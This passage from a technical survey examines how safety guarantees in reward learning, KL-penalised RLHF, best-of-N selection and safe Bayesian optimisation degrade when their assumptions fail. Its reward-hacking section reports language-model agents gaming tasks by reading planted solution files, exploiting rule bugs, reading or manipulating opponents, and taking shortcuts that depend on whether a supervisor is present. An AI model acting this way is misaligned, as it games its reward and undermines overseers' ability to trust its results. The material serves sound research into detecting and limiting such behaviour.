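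The attack needs less corruption per round as the run gets longer. If regret on clean data grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a learner with a million rounds tries B 10,000 times. The adversary then needs a total corruption of 2,000, or 0.002 per round, to cause a regret of 99,000. A learner that kept trying B for longer would be harder to mislead but would have higher regret on clean data. The quantilising agent's threshold involves the same trade-off.

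*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) extends the approach to learning from comparisons. Its budget counts the preference labels that an adversary flips, and the regret bound again grows in proportion to that budget. To test such a method outside its assumptions, an experimenter would fix the budget supplied to the algorithm and raise the actual number of flipped labels past it, once with random flips and once with deliberately chosen ones. Wu's experiments with swapped labels varied corruption in a similar way, but their reward models had no budget.

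### Planted exploits and hidden scores

None of these theorems covers a language model that works with files and tools. But researchers have recently built environments for such agents in which they know exactly where the reward is wrong. Testing a method outside the assumptions of its proof requires this knowledge.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated file system to 21 text games and plants exploits in it. In single-player games, the agent can find a file with the solution, or source code that reveals a bug in the rules. For example, in Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, the bug lets the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the agent can read the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. A program records every use of a planted exploit, so no person or other model has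 to judge the transcripts.

Each of the 12 models made five attempts at every game, with three rounds per attempt. The hack rate is the share of attempts in which the model used a planted exploit at least once.

| Exploit | Games | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the solution | 13 | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Using a bug in the rules | 5 | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0–60% |
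| Inserting text for the opponent | 8 | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The average across all four was 17.2 percent. A low rate for one exploit didn't predict a low rate for another. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, never read a solution but used a bug in 40 percent of attempts. In experiments with five of the models, hack rates generally rose as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rates but not to zero. In a series of Wordle games, after a model had read the solution once, it almost always did so again.

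These rates may overstate deliberate cheating. The instructions required the models to follow the rules of the game but didn't specify which files they could open, so a model might open one while exploring. A weak model might also trigger a bug by accident. But the rates may also miss some cheating, because the program can detect only planted exploits.

The environments also have settings that an experimenter could vary to plot a degradation curve. The solution file has six levels of concealment, from a location revealed in the prompt to an encrypted file whose key is in another folder. Roth and colleagues found that models used exploits less when the exploits were harder to reach. An experimenter could also plant one exploit, then two, then five, which would be the closest equivalent to raising q.

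In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used hidden scores instead. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of nine small test environments, into text. In five of them, the agent's observed reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In one, a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score. GPT-5-mini, without training on the task, averaged an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4.

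A model can show such a gap without pursuing the wrong reward, because the prompts didn't state the goal. In a simplified boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. A good hidden score can also be accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well in a test of whether agents avoid being switched off, but only because it mistook the tile that could switch it off for an item to collect.

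Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models had low observed rewards and low hidden scores, with no comparable gap between the two. In the boat race, agents earn observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The two larger models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which raised their observed reward to about 22 but left their hidden score near zero.

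The loop gave no more observed reward than racing. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training, got an observed reward of 24.1 and a hidden score of 48.4. An agent that knew both strategies and chose between them at random would have raced about half the time, but the trained models settled on the loop before they had tried a full lap. Longer histories and finer feedback on individual steps didn't help in the environments where Çağatan and Zhao tried them, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the unsafe shortcut in the supervisor task. The quantilising agent's guarantee holds only after the agent has visited every state, so its random choice would not have helped these models, which never found the better option.

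## Limiting optimisation when reward errors have heavy tails

The quantilising agent limits optimisation by choosing at random among high-scoring states. Developers of language models usually start instead from a base policy, a trusted model that already writes acceptable text, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it during training. The reward model in RLHF learns from human judgements of fairly ordinary text, so its scores are less reliable for text that the base policy would rarely write. The penalty is meant to keep the new policy writing text that the reward model can score reliably.

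### The KL penalty

The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence of the new policy π from the base policy π₀:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For each response y, the logarithm measures how much more often the new policy gives it than the base policy does, and the sum averages this over the new policy's responses. If the base policy tells a joke 1 percent of the time and the new policy tells it 50 percent of the time, with all other responses keeping their relative frequencies, the divergence is about 1.6.

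Training maximises the average observed reward minus a penalty of β times the divergence. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's base probability by e^(U/β), where U is the observed reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a fixed budget.

### Light and heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when such a penalty protects the true reward. They write the observed reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The answer depends on how fast the tail of the error, the probability that X exceeds x, falls as x grows. A tail is heavy if it eventually lies above every exponential curve e^(−sx) with s > 0, and light otherwise. Power-law tails such as 1/x³ are heavy, and the tail of a normal distribution is light.

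If V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as β falls towards zero. This result depends on independence, because e^(U/β) is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), so an independent error doesn't change how much the policy raises V. If V and X are normal under the base policy, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, setting β to 1 raises the average true reward by 4, and setting it to 0.1 raises it by 40. Strictly, the argument needs tails thinner than every exponential, because with an exponential tail no best policy exists once β is small enough.

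If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies gain unlimited observed reward and almost no true reward, at a divergence close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a very high reward t. Raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, and otherwise leave the base policy's proportions unchanged.
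2. This adds at least about c to the average observed reward, since the policy gets t or more with probability c/t.
3. If the base policy exceeds t with probability q, the divergence is at most (c/t) ln(1/q).
4. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t. The divergence therefore shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain stays at c or more.
5. A second theorem says that a tiny divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only by a tiny amount. The true reward therefore hardly moves, and nearly all the gain is error.

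For example, suppose that the base policy gets a reward above one million with probability 10⁻¹⁸, as it would if its chance of exceeding x were 1/x³. A policy that raises this to one in a thousand gains at least about 1,000 in expected reward. The divergence is

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-18}} + 0.999\,\ln 0.999 \approx 0.034,$$

or about a fiftieth of what the extra jokes cost. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, the same gain would cost about 1,000, and twice the gain would cost about twice as much.

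The table gives the divergence for the same gain of about 1,000, obtained from rarer and larger rewards.

| Chance of a reward above x | One million, 1 time in 10³ | One billion, 1 time in 10⁶ | One trillion, 1 time in 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 0.034 | 0.000047 | 0.00000006 |
| e^(−√x) | 0.99 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| e^(−x^0.9) | 251 | 126 | 63 |
| e^(−x) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first three tails are heavy, so the possible gain in error jumps from zero to unlimited as soon as the divergence budget exceeds zero. But in the third row, a gain of 1,000 at a divergence of 0.035 would require rewards above 10⁴⁴. If the reward model's scores have a realistic maximum, the protection from limiting divergence weakens gradually as the tail gets heavier.

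### Why a KL budget gives no warning

A developer who monitors the divergence would see it fall as the exploit became more extreme. Reading the output might not reveal the exploit either, because someone who reads 100 responses has a 90 percent chance of missing an exploit that occurs once in a thousand responses, and would almost certainly miss one that occurs once in a million.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the divergence and the reward will both grow during training, which could allow the true reward to grow too. They also trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, using a reward model as the true reward and adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The program adjusted β to keep the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with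 more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the observed reward passed a billion. This shows that the failure can occur under an extreme violation, but they tested only one error function. They also note that capping the reward would have prevented the result.

Kwa and colleagues' simulations of simple selection come closer to a full out-of-assumption test. They drew N pairs of true reward and error, kept the pair with the highest sum, and repeated this 100 times for values of N up to 65,536. With normal errors, the in-assumption control, the true reward rose steadily with N. With heavy-tailed errors from lognormal or Student's t distributions, it rose and then declined, peaking at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases. With the Lévy distribution, which has an even heavier tail, selection never clearly helped. They also proved that, under slightly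 stronger conditions, selecting only responses above an ever higher reward threshold brings the average true reward back to its starting level, because an extremely high sum most likely comes from one extreme value of the variable with the heavier tail.

### When the error depends on the true reward

Light tails don't protect the true reward if the error depends on it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But large errors occur only in the middle range, so the responses with the highest observed rewards come from there too. As selection gets stricter, the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit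 as 0, but selection also favours the top of the middle range.)

In real reward models, the error probably isn't independent of the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that strong optimisation against small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues, whose measurements suggested light tails, think dependence between error and true reward is the best explanation. A tester should therefore try dependent errors before heavy-tailed ones, since the positive theorem relies on independence and that assumption is less likely to hold than light tails.

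### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to each score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama result because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

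Samples of this size cannot show what happens at much lower probabilities, because the chance of seeing a one-in-10¹⁸ event in 30,000 draws is about 3 in 10¹⁴. The failure also does not require a smooth heavy tail. Suppose that scores are normal except for a bug that gives a score of one million to one response in a billion. A sample of 30,000 would miss the bug 99.997 percent of the time, yet a policy that triggered it once in a thousand responses would raise its average reward by about 1,000 at a divergence of 0.013. Strictly, no language model's reward is heavy-tailed, because a finite set of texts has a highest score, so the practical question is how much divergence a policy needs to gain each extra unit of reward.

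A search can test more directly for an exploit that raises reward with little divergence. Kwa and colleagues used a program that changes tokens to raise the Starling reward model's score. Its best sequence scored only 2.24 and had a probability of about e^(−1,340) under the Llama model. A policy that used this sequence for 1 percent of its responses would have a divergence of 13 and add less than 0.03 to the average reward, which is over 500 units of divergence per unit of reward. With the same divergence, a policy could give only responses from the top 1.6 in a million by reward. The search is better evidence against such an exploit than the random samples are, but it used one method on one reward model, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It also measured the observed reward rather than the errors in it, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving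 them.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another way to measure departure is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}-1$$

Chi-squared divergence penalises the ratio of the policy's probability to the base policy's, whereas KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio. Raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻³ gives a chi-squared divergence of about a trillion, but a KL divergence of only 0.034. A policy can't raise the average reward by more than σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy.

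This limit assumes that the standard deviation is finite. If the chance of a reward exceeding x is 1/x^1.5, the standard deviation is infinite and the earlier construction works again. A gain of 1,000 then requires a chi-squared divergence of 1,000 with rewards of a million, 1 with rewards of a trillion, and 0.001 with rewards of 10¹⁸. The chi-squared penalty therefore limits the gain for much heavier tails than the KL penalty does, though not for all tails.

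*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves similar limits for a wider family, the Rényi divergences of order above 1, where order 2 corresponds to chi-squared. The theorem covers tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which includes the middle rows of the table above but not power laws. It limits the gain in observed reward, but the true reward could still fall.

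To say anything about the true reward, a theorem has to connect it to the observed one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume a correlation r between the two across the states and actions that the base policy visits. In rarely visited states, the observed reward may be badly wrong. If a policy raises the observed reward by g standard deviations, and never does anything that the base policy never does, its gain in true reward is at least

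$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.7, the guaranteed gain is 0.125. If the correlation is really 0.6, the bound becomes −0.17, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. The guarantee weakens smoothly as r falls, but a designer who can't measure the true reward can't check r either.

The divergence in this theorem compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, whereas the divergence usually used in RLHF compares only the choice of action in each state. The two divergences are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but led to dangerous glucose levels.

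Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In the diabetes simulator, the base policy had a true reward of −72,600, and training without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. Training with a KL penalty on actions gave −73,400. Applying the KL penalty to visits to states and actions gave −48,900, and replacing it with a chi-squared penalty gave −47,600, so most of the improvement came from penalising visits instead of actions. In the chatbot environment, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, which is within the variation between runs, and in a pandemic simulator a KL penalty gave the best result. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer without access to the true reward would have to guess. The experiments also didn't vary the correlation r. To test the theorem outside its assumptions, an experimenter could set the penalty for r =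 0.8 and then use observed rewards with progressively lower correlations.

### Choosing the best of N responses

Developers can also optimise without further training, by drawing N responses from the base policy and returning the one with the highest observed reward. Unlike a KL budget, this best-of-N method limits how much more likely any response can become, to at most N times its original probability. With N = 1,000, it could raise the probability of the one-in-10¹⁸ event to at most one in 10¹⁵.

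Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a regret bound for it. They assume that rewards lie between zero and a known maximum, and that the squared error of the observed reward, averaged over the base policy's responses, is ε². They also need coverage, which in this setting describes how well the base policy's responses include good ones. It enters as a number C, which is larger when a good policy relies on responses that the base policy seldom gives. With a maximum reward of 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is at most

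$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term falls as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term follows from the cap on probabilities, which means selection can multiply the average squared error by at most N. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at N = 100 and 0.33 at N = 1,000. By N = 10,000 it exceeds the maximum reward, so it guarantees nothing. If the error is 0.03 instead, the bound at N = 100 rises to 0.4. The bound increases linearly with the error, and more steeply when N is larger.

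A rare flaw shows why the second term is hard to avoid. If one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, ε is 0.01. A sample of 100 responses contains such a response 1 percent of the time, and a sample of 10,000 contains one 63 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues proved that regret can grow with √N in this way.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, randomly accepts or rejects samples to imitate a policy trained with a chi-squared penalty. Once N is large enough, its regret bound no longer rises with N. The best penalty strength depends on C and ε, which a designer may not know. If the true error is three times the assumed one, the bound is about 4.3 times what the designer expected. It would be three times as large if the designer had known the true error and set the penalty to match.

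In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of InferenceTimePessimism over best-of-N depended on both the task and the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 selection with the smallest reward model lowered the accuracy of a small model, Phi-3-Mini, by 5.6 percent relative to the base policy, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4 percent. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the two methods were almost level with the smallest reward model, but with the largest, InferenceTimePessimism raised accuracy by 26.7 percent and best-of-N by 21.7 percent. Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences between the methods are not statistically significant.

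### A pessimistic score tested on unfamiliar questions

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of individual unfamiliar responses. They train a small network, the error predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unlike those in training, so they subtract a multiple of this error from the observed reward before choosing the best of N responses.

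The method works only if the responses it is used on resemble those the predictor was trained on. Yu, Wu and Block deliberately broke this condition by training the predictor only on responses to GSM8K questions, then testing it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

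| Questions | Reward model only | Error predictor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The combined method lost 2 percent of its peak accuracy on GSM8K, 18 percent on MATH-500 and 41 percent on BigBench-Hard. It did better than the reward model alone, which lost 90 percent on BigBench-Hard. But on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than the combined method. Yu and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty where the reward model is less reliable, but the designer would need to know where that is.

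Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from the predictor filtering out badly formatted answers rather than detecting unreliable scores. GSM8K answers have to appear in a set format, and Yu and colleagues found that the predictor favoured responses that followed this format, while the reward model favoured long explanations.

Their theorem doesn't explain these results either. It assumes normally distributed responses and a reward model whose errors are unrelated to the true reward. In this light-tailed, independent case, ordinary best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, although it falls 29 percent short of the best possible choice at every N if the error varies as much as the true reward. The decline in the experiments must therefore come from something the theorem leaves out.

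The three sets of questions differ in more than their distance from the predictor's training data. The reward model is also less reliable on the harder sets, so the larger losses there could come from either the predictor or the reward model. An experimenter could separate the two by training a second predictor on responses to other BigBench-Hard questions and repeating the test with the same reward model. This would be fairly easy, since training the predictor requires questions but no correct answers.

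## Safe exploration when the supplied constants are wrong

A designer can correct a badly chosen chatbot penalty after seeing that it makes the answers worse. When an engineer tunes a robot arm by trial and error, however, one bad setting can break the arm. Safe exploration methods are meant to avoid such settings, but their guarantees rely on constants the engineer must supply before the first trial.

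### How SafeOpt chooses what to try

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, searches for the setting x with the highest performance f(x). It aims never to try a setting whose performance is below a safety threshold h. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe how it works:

1. The engineer supplies at least one safe setting to start from, and a limit L on how steeply performance can change between settings (a Lipschitz bound).
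2. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This statistical model gives every setting an estimated performance μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the settings already tried and large far from them.
3. It draws error bars of μ(x) ± βσ(x), where β is a multiplier.
4. It extends the safe set. If the lower end of the error bar at a safe setting clears the threshold by some margin, all settings within a distance of margin/L count as safe too.
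5. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that could be the best and those that could extend the set further. It tries whichever of these has the widest error bar.
6. It adds the new measurement and returns to step 2.

The multiplier β controls how cautious the algorithm is. Suppose the threshold is 0, the estimate at a safe setting is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and performance changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. With β = 2, the lower end of the error bar is 1.1, so the safe set grows by 0.275 in each direction. With β = 5 it grows by 0.125, and with β = 8 it doesn't grow at all.

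For the guarantee to hold, the true function must stay inside the error bars everywhere and throughout the run, except with a small probability δ. Fiedler and colleagues use a multiplier that achieves this:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}$$

The first term, B, is an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The norm measures the function's complexity. The second term covers measurement noise. R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process uses, I is the identity matrix, and K_t is the matrix of similarities between the settings tried so far.

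The norm depends on a kernel, a formula for how similar two settings are. A common kernel gives 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Functions in the RKHS are sums of kernel-shaped bumps, and the norm is larger if the bumps are taller or if the function changes quickly between similar settings. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. A function that equals 3 at two settings with a similarity of 0.9 can have a norm as low as 3.1. If it equals 3 at one and −3 at the other, its norm is at least 13.4.

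Knowing how fast a motor's speed can change doesn't give an engineer the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Measurements don't provide an upper bound either, since a function can always drop sharply between the settings already tried. Programmers have avoided the problem by fixing β at 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation used such a shortcut, which removes the guarantee.

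### Supplying a norm that is too small

Fiedler and colleagues tested both an understated norm and a fixed multiplier. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average, so part of the range was unsafe. They took the slope limit from the function itself and added 10 percent. They ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on every function with δ = 0.01, which allows about 100 unsafe runs in 10,000. A run was unsafe if the algorithm tried even one setting below the threshold.

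| Supplied constant | Unsafe runs in 10,000, worst function | Unsafe runs, average of all functions | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 2,862 | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm of 2.5 | 1,338 | 0.859% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm of 10 (correct) | 0 | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm of 20 | 0 | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The run with the correct norm is the control because it satisfies the proof's assumptions, and the guarantee held there by a wide margin. With a norm of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, unsafe runs on the worst function were 13 times more common than δ allows. The rate of unsafe runs averaged over all functions was still below 1 percent, so an experimenter who reported only the average would have concluded that the fourfold error did no harm. The result on the worst function matters because the guarantee covers each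 function separately, and someone tuning a real machine has only one function.

The figures show little about the shape of the degradation curve, because they include only one norm that violates the assumption. Unsafe runs might increase steadily as the supplied norm falls from 10 to 2.5, or they might stay at zero until 3 and then rise sharply. The fixed multiplier provides some evidence, because it is lower than any multiplier the formula produces for a norm of 2.5. Lowering the norm by 7.5 added 1,338 unsafe runs, and the smaller change in caution from switching to the fixed multiplier may have added another 1,524. The curve therefore probably gets steeper as the error bars shrink, although the noise term makes the exact size of the second step unclear.

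The proof supports a better prediction, that the worst possible shortfall below the safety threshold grows in proportion to the violation, even if the number of unsafe runs doesn't. If the true norm is N and the engineer supplies a smaller B, each error bar is too short by (N − B)σ(x). A setting that the algorithm accepts can therefore fall below the threshold by at most (N − B) times the standard deviation at the setting used to certify it as safe. With N = 10, B = 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the worst possible shortfall is 0.75.

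Slightly understating the norm may also do no harm. Without measurement noise, only the part of the function that the data haven't yet revealed can cause an error. If the fitted curve already has a norm of M, the error is at most σ(x)√(N² − M²). With N = 10 and M = 8, a supplied norm of 6 is enough to cover this error. A supplied norm of 2.5 isn't enough until M reaches 9.7, so the danger is greatest early in the run, when M is still small. To see how the harm changes with the size of the understatement, an experimenter could repeat the runs with supplied norms of 9, 8, 7 and so on, using the same functions and noise each time, and record whether a shortfall occurred in each run and how deep the deepest one was.

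In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) varied the ratio of the supplied norm to the true norm for one constraint function, with a norm of 1.69 and runs of 20 trials. SafeOpt made no unsafe choices when the ratio was 1 or more and the kernel was right. When the ratio was below 1, its rate of unsafe choices exceeded the target. For this function, SafeOpt therefore began to miss the target close to the true norm, but one function isn't enough to tell whether that is typical.

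They also gave SafeOpt a kernel whose length scale, the distance over which settings count as similar, was three times the true value. The supplied norm was correct for the true kernel. In runs of 50 trials, more than 30 percent of SafeOpt's choices were unsafe for a considerable part of the run. The norm is defined by the kernel, so an engineer who gets the length scale wrong also has the wrong norm. For the function above that drops from 3 to −3, tripling the length scale raises the smallest possible norm from 13.4 to 39.

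Fiedler and colleagues tried a length scale four times too long, with a kernel from a different family. They report unsafe choices in 12.57 percent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above 1 percent. With the right length scale, switching to a different kernel family made almost no difference to performance.

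### Supplying a norm that is too large

Supplying a very large norm as a precaution makes the guarantee hold, but the algorithm may never leave its starting point. After one measurement with a noise variance of 0.01, the standard deviation at that setting is about 0.1. Even ignoring the noise term, a norm of 10 requires the starting setting to be about 1 unit above the threshold before any neighbour qualifies as safe, and a norm of 20 requires 2 units.

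In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, doubling the norm from its correct value raised the share of runs that never got started from 30 to 68 percent. Final performance, which measures how far the best setting found is above the threshold as a share of the maximum possible, fell only from 82 to 77 percent. This decline looks small partly because some starting settings were already good. Since almost a third of runs never got started even with the correct norm, a user under pressure to get results has a reason to supply a smaller one.

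*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tests SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. With a supplied norm of 1, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings, and with 25 it stayed safe but didn't find the best setting in the available trials. The same pattern appeared when SafeOpt adjusted trained policies in simulated control tasks. A supplied norm that was too small led to frequent failures, including crashes of a simulated lunar lander, while one that was too large mostly made the search progress slowly or stop early.

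### Replacing the norm with another assumption

Fiedler and colleagues propose Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which removes the norm from the safety rule. SafeOpt already needs a slope limit L, and LoSBO adds a limit E on the error of any single measurement. If the algorithm measures a performance of y at a setting, it accepts every setting within a distance d for which

$$y - E - Ld \geq h.$$

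The proof is that true performance is at least y − E at the measured setting and can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so it is still at least h at distance d. The Gaussian process now affects only which safe setting the algorithm tries next, so a wrong kernel or multiplier can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

LoSBO had no unsafe runs on the 100 functions, got started in all but 0.018 percent of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.9 percent. But these runs were all controls for LoSBO, since the slope limit was the true function's plus 10 percent and the noise limit was twice the real maximum. The tests with wrong kernels broke assumptions that LoSBO's guarantee doesn't use, so they don't show what happens if the engineer gets the slope limit wrong.

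The proof can again be used to predict what happens when L is too small. Suppose that y − E is 1 unit above the threshold and the engineer sets L to 2, so LoSBO accepts settings up to 0.5 away. If the true slope can reach 2.2, performance there may be 0.1 below the threshold. In general, if the true slope exceeds L by at most a given percentage, the shortfall is at most that percentage of the margin between y − E and the threshold. The shortfall doesn't build up over the run, because each extension starts from a new measurement. Setting L even slightly too low can still break a machine that fails at the threshold, but a machine that only performs worse below it would lose only a little performance.

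For mechanical systems, LoSBO's assumption of a slope limit is easier to defend than an assumed limit on the norm. Physics or a good simulator can often provide a limit on how fast a quantity changes, but neither gives a limit on the norm as directly. Tokmak and colleagues object that a slope limit is about as hard to estimate as a norm. This is true if the only information is data from the machine, since collecting those data already requires safe trials.

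Their own algorithm still uses the norm but estimates it during the run. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and computes the norm of each. It then discards the largest norms, almost 80 of them, and uses the next largest or a neural network's estimate, whichever is higher. As measurements accumulate, the random functions can differ less from the true one, and the estimate gets tighter.

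The guarantee depends on the true function's norm behaving like another draw from the distribution of the random norms, which Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge amounts to a prior belief about the function. With their settings, the chance of a safe run is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent, so the guarantee allows a failure rate of up to about 11 percent, compared with 1 percent for SafeOpt. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the algorithm underestimated the norm twice, while the theorem allowed about 20 such errors.

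However, those 200 functions are sums of randomly placed bumps, much like the random ones, so the result is close to a control. A stronger test would use functions that are smooth near the starting point and have a narrow, deep drop elsewhere. The measurements would then look ordinary until the algorithm reached the edge of the drop. The same algorithm tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials without an unsafe one. This is encouraging, but nobody knows the pendulum's true norm, so nobody knows how far the assumption was violated.

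Zhang and colleagues' SAFE-BOCP makes no assumptions about the shape of the function but allows some unsafe trials. It uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts error bars in response to feedback so that errors stay below a chosen rate. The algorithm keeps a running tally that rises sharply after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one. A higher tally means a larger multiplier. When the tally reaches 1, the multiplier becomes infinite, and the algorithm uses only the settings known to be safe at the start until enough safe trials have brought the tally down.

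The target can therefore hold for any function, but the method isn't necessarily cautious before its first failure. In their 20-trial experiment, the target was for at most 10 percent of trials to be unsafe. If the tally starts at zero with their settings, the error bars have no width at first. The first unsafe trial then raises the tally to almost 2, and the algorithm stays at the starting settings for the rest of the run. One unsafe trial in 20 meets the target, but that trial may have been very bad.

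Zhang and colleagues found that the method met its targets even with the wrong length scale. In the 50-trial runs, it reached 97.5 percent of the best possible performance by trial 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5 percent. One of their applications is a film recommender that counts a rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. Limiting the failure rate makes sense there because a viewer can tolerate a few poor films, but it is much less useful for a robot arm that a single failure could break.

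SAFE-BOCP still assumes that the starting settings are safe, and it fails abruptly if they aren't. Returning to them then causes another unsafe trial, which raises the tally further, so the algorithm never leaves them. Almost every remaining trial is unsafe, whatever the target. The basic version also needs exact feedback about safety. With noisy feedback, the user has to supply a limit on how often large errors occur, and that constant can also be wrong.

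### Shields built from a wrong model

SafeOpt tries one setting at a time. An agent that takes many actions in sequence can instead use a shield, a program that blocks actions it calculates to be too dangerous. The calculation uses a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process. A typical shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. The guarantee assumes the model's transition probabilities are right.

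Estimating them from data introduces errors that a simple shield does not account for. Suppose that θ is 5 percent and an action leads to harm 10 percent of the time. In 20 trials, there is a 39 percent chance of seeing harm at most once, in which case the shield would estimate the risk at 5 percent or less and allow the action. With 200 trials, the chance of this mistake falls to 0.8 percent.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compared simple shields with robust ones, which use the worst value in the confidence interval for each probability. If harm occurs once in 20 trials, a 95 percent interval extends to about 25 percent, so a robust shield with the same limit would block the action. The paper's shield also tracks how much risk is still allowed in the episode, so that many small risks can't add up to a large one.

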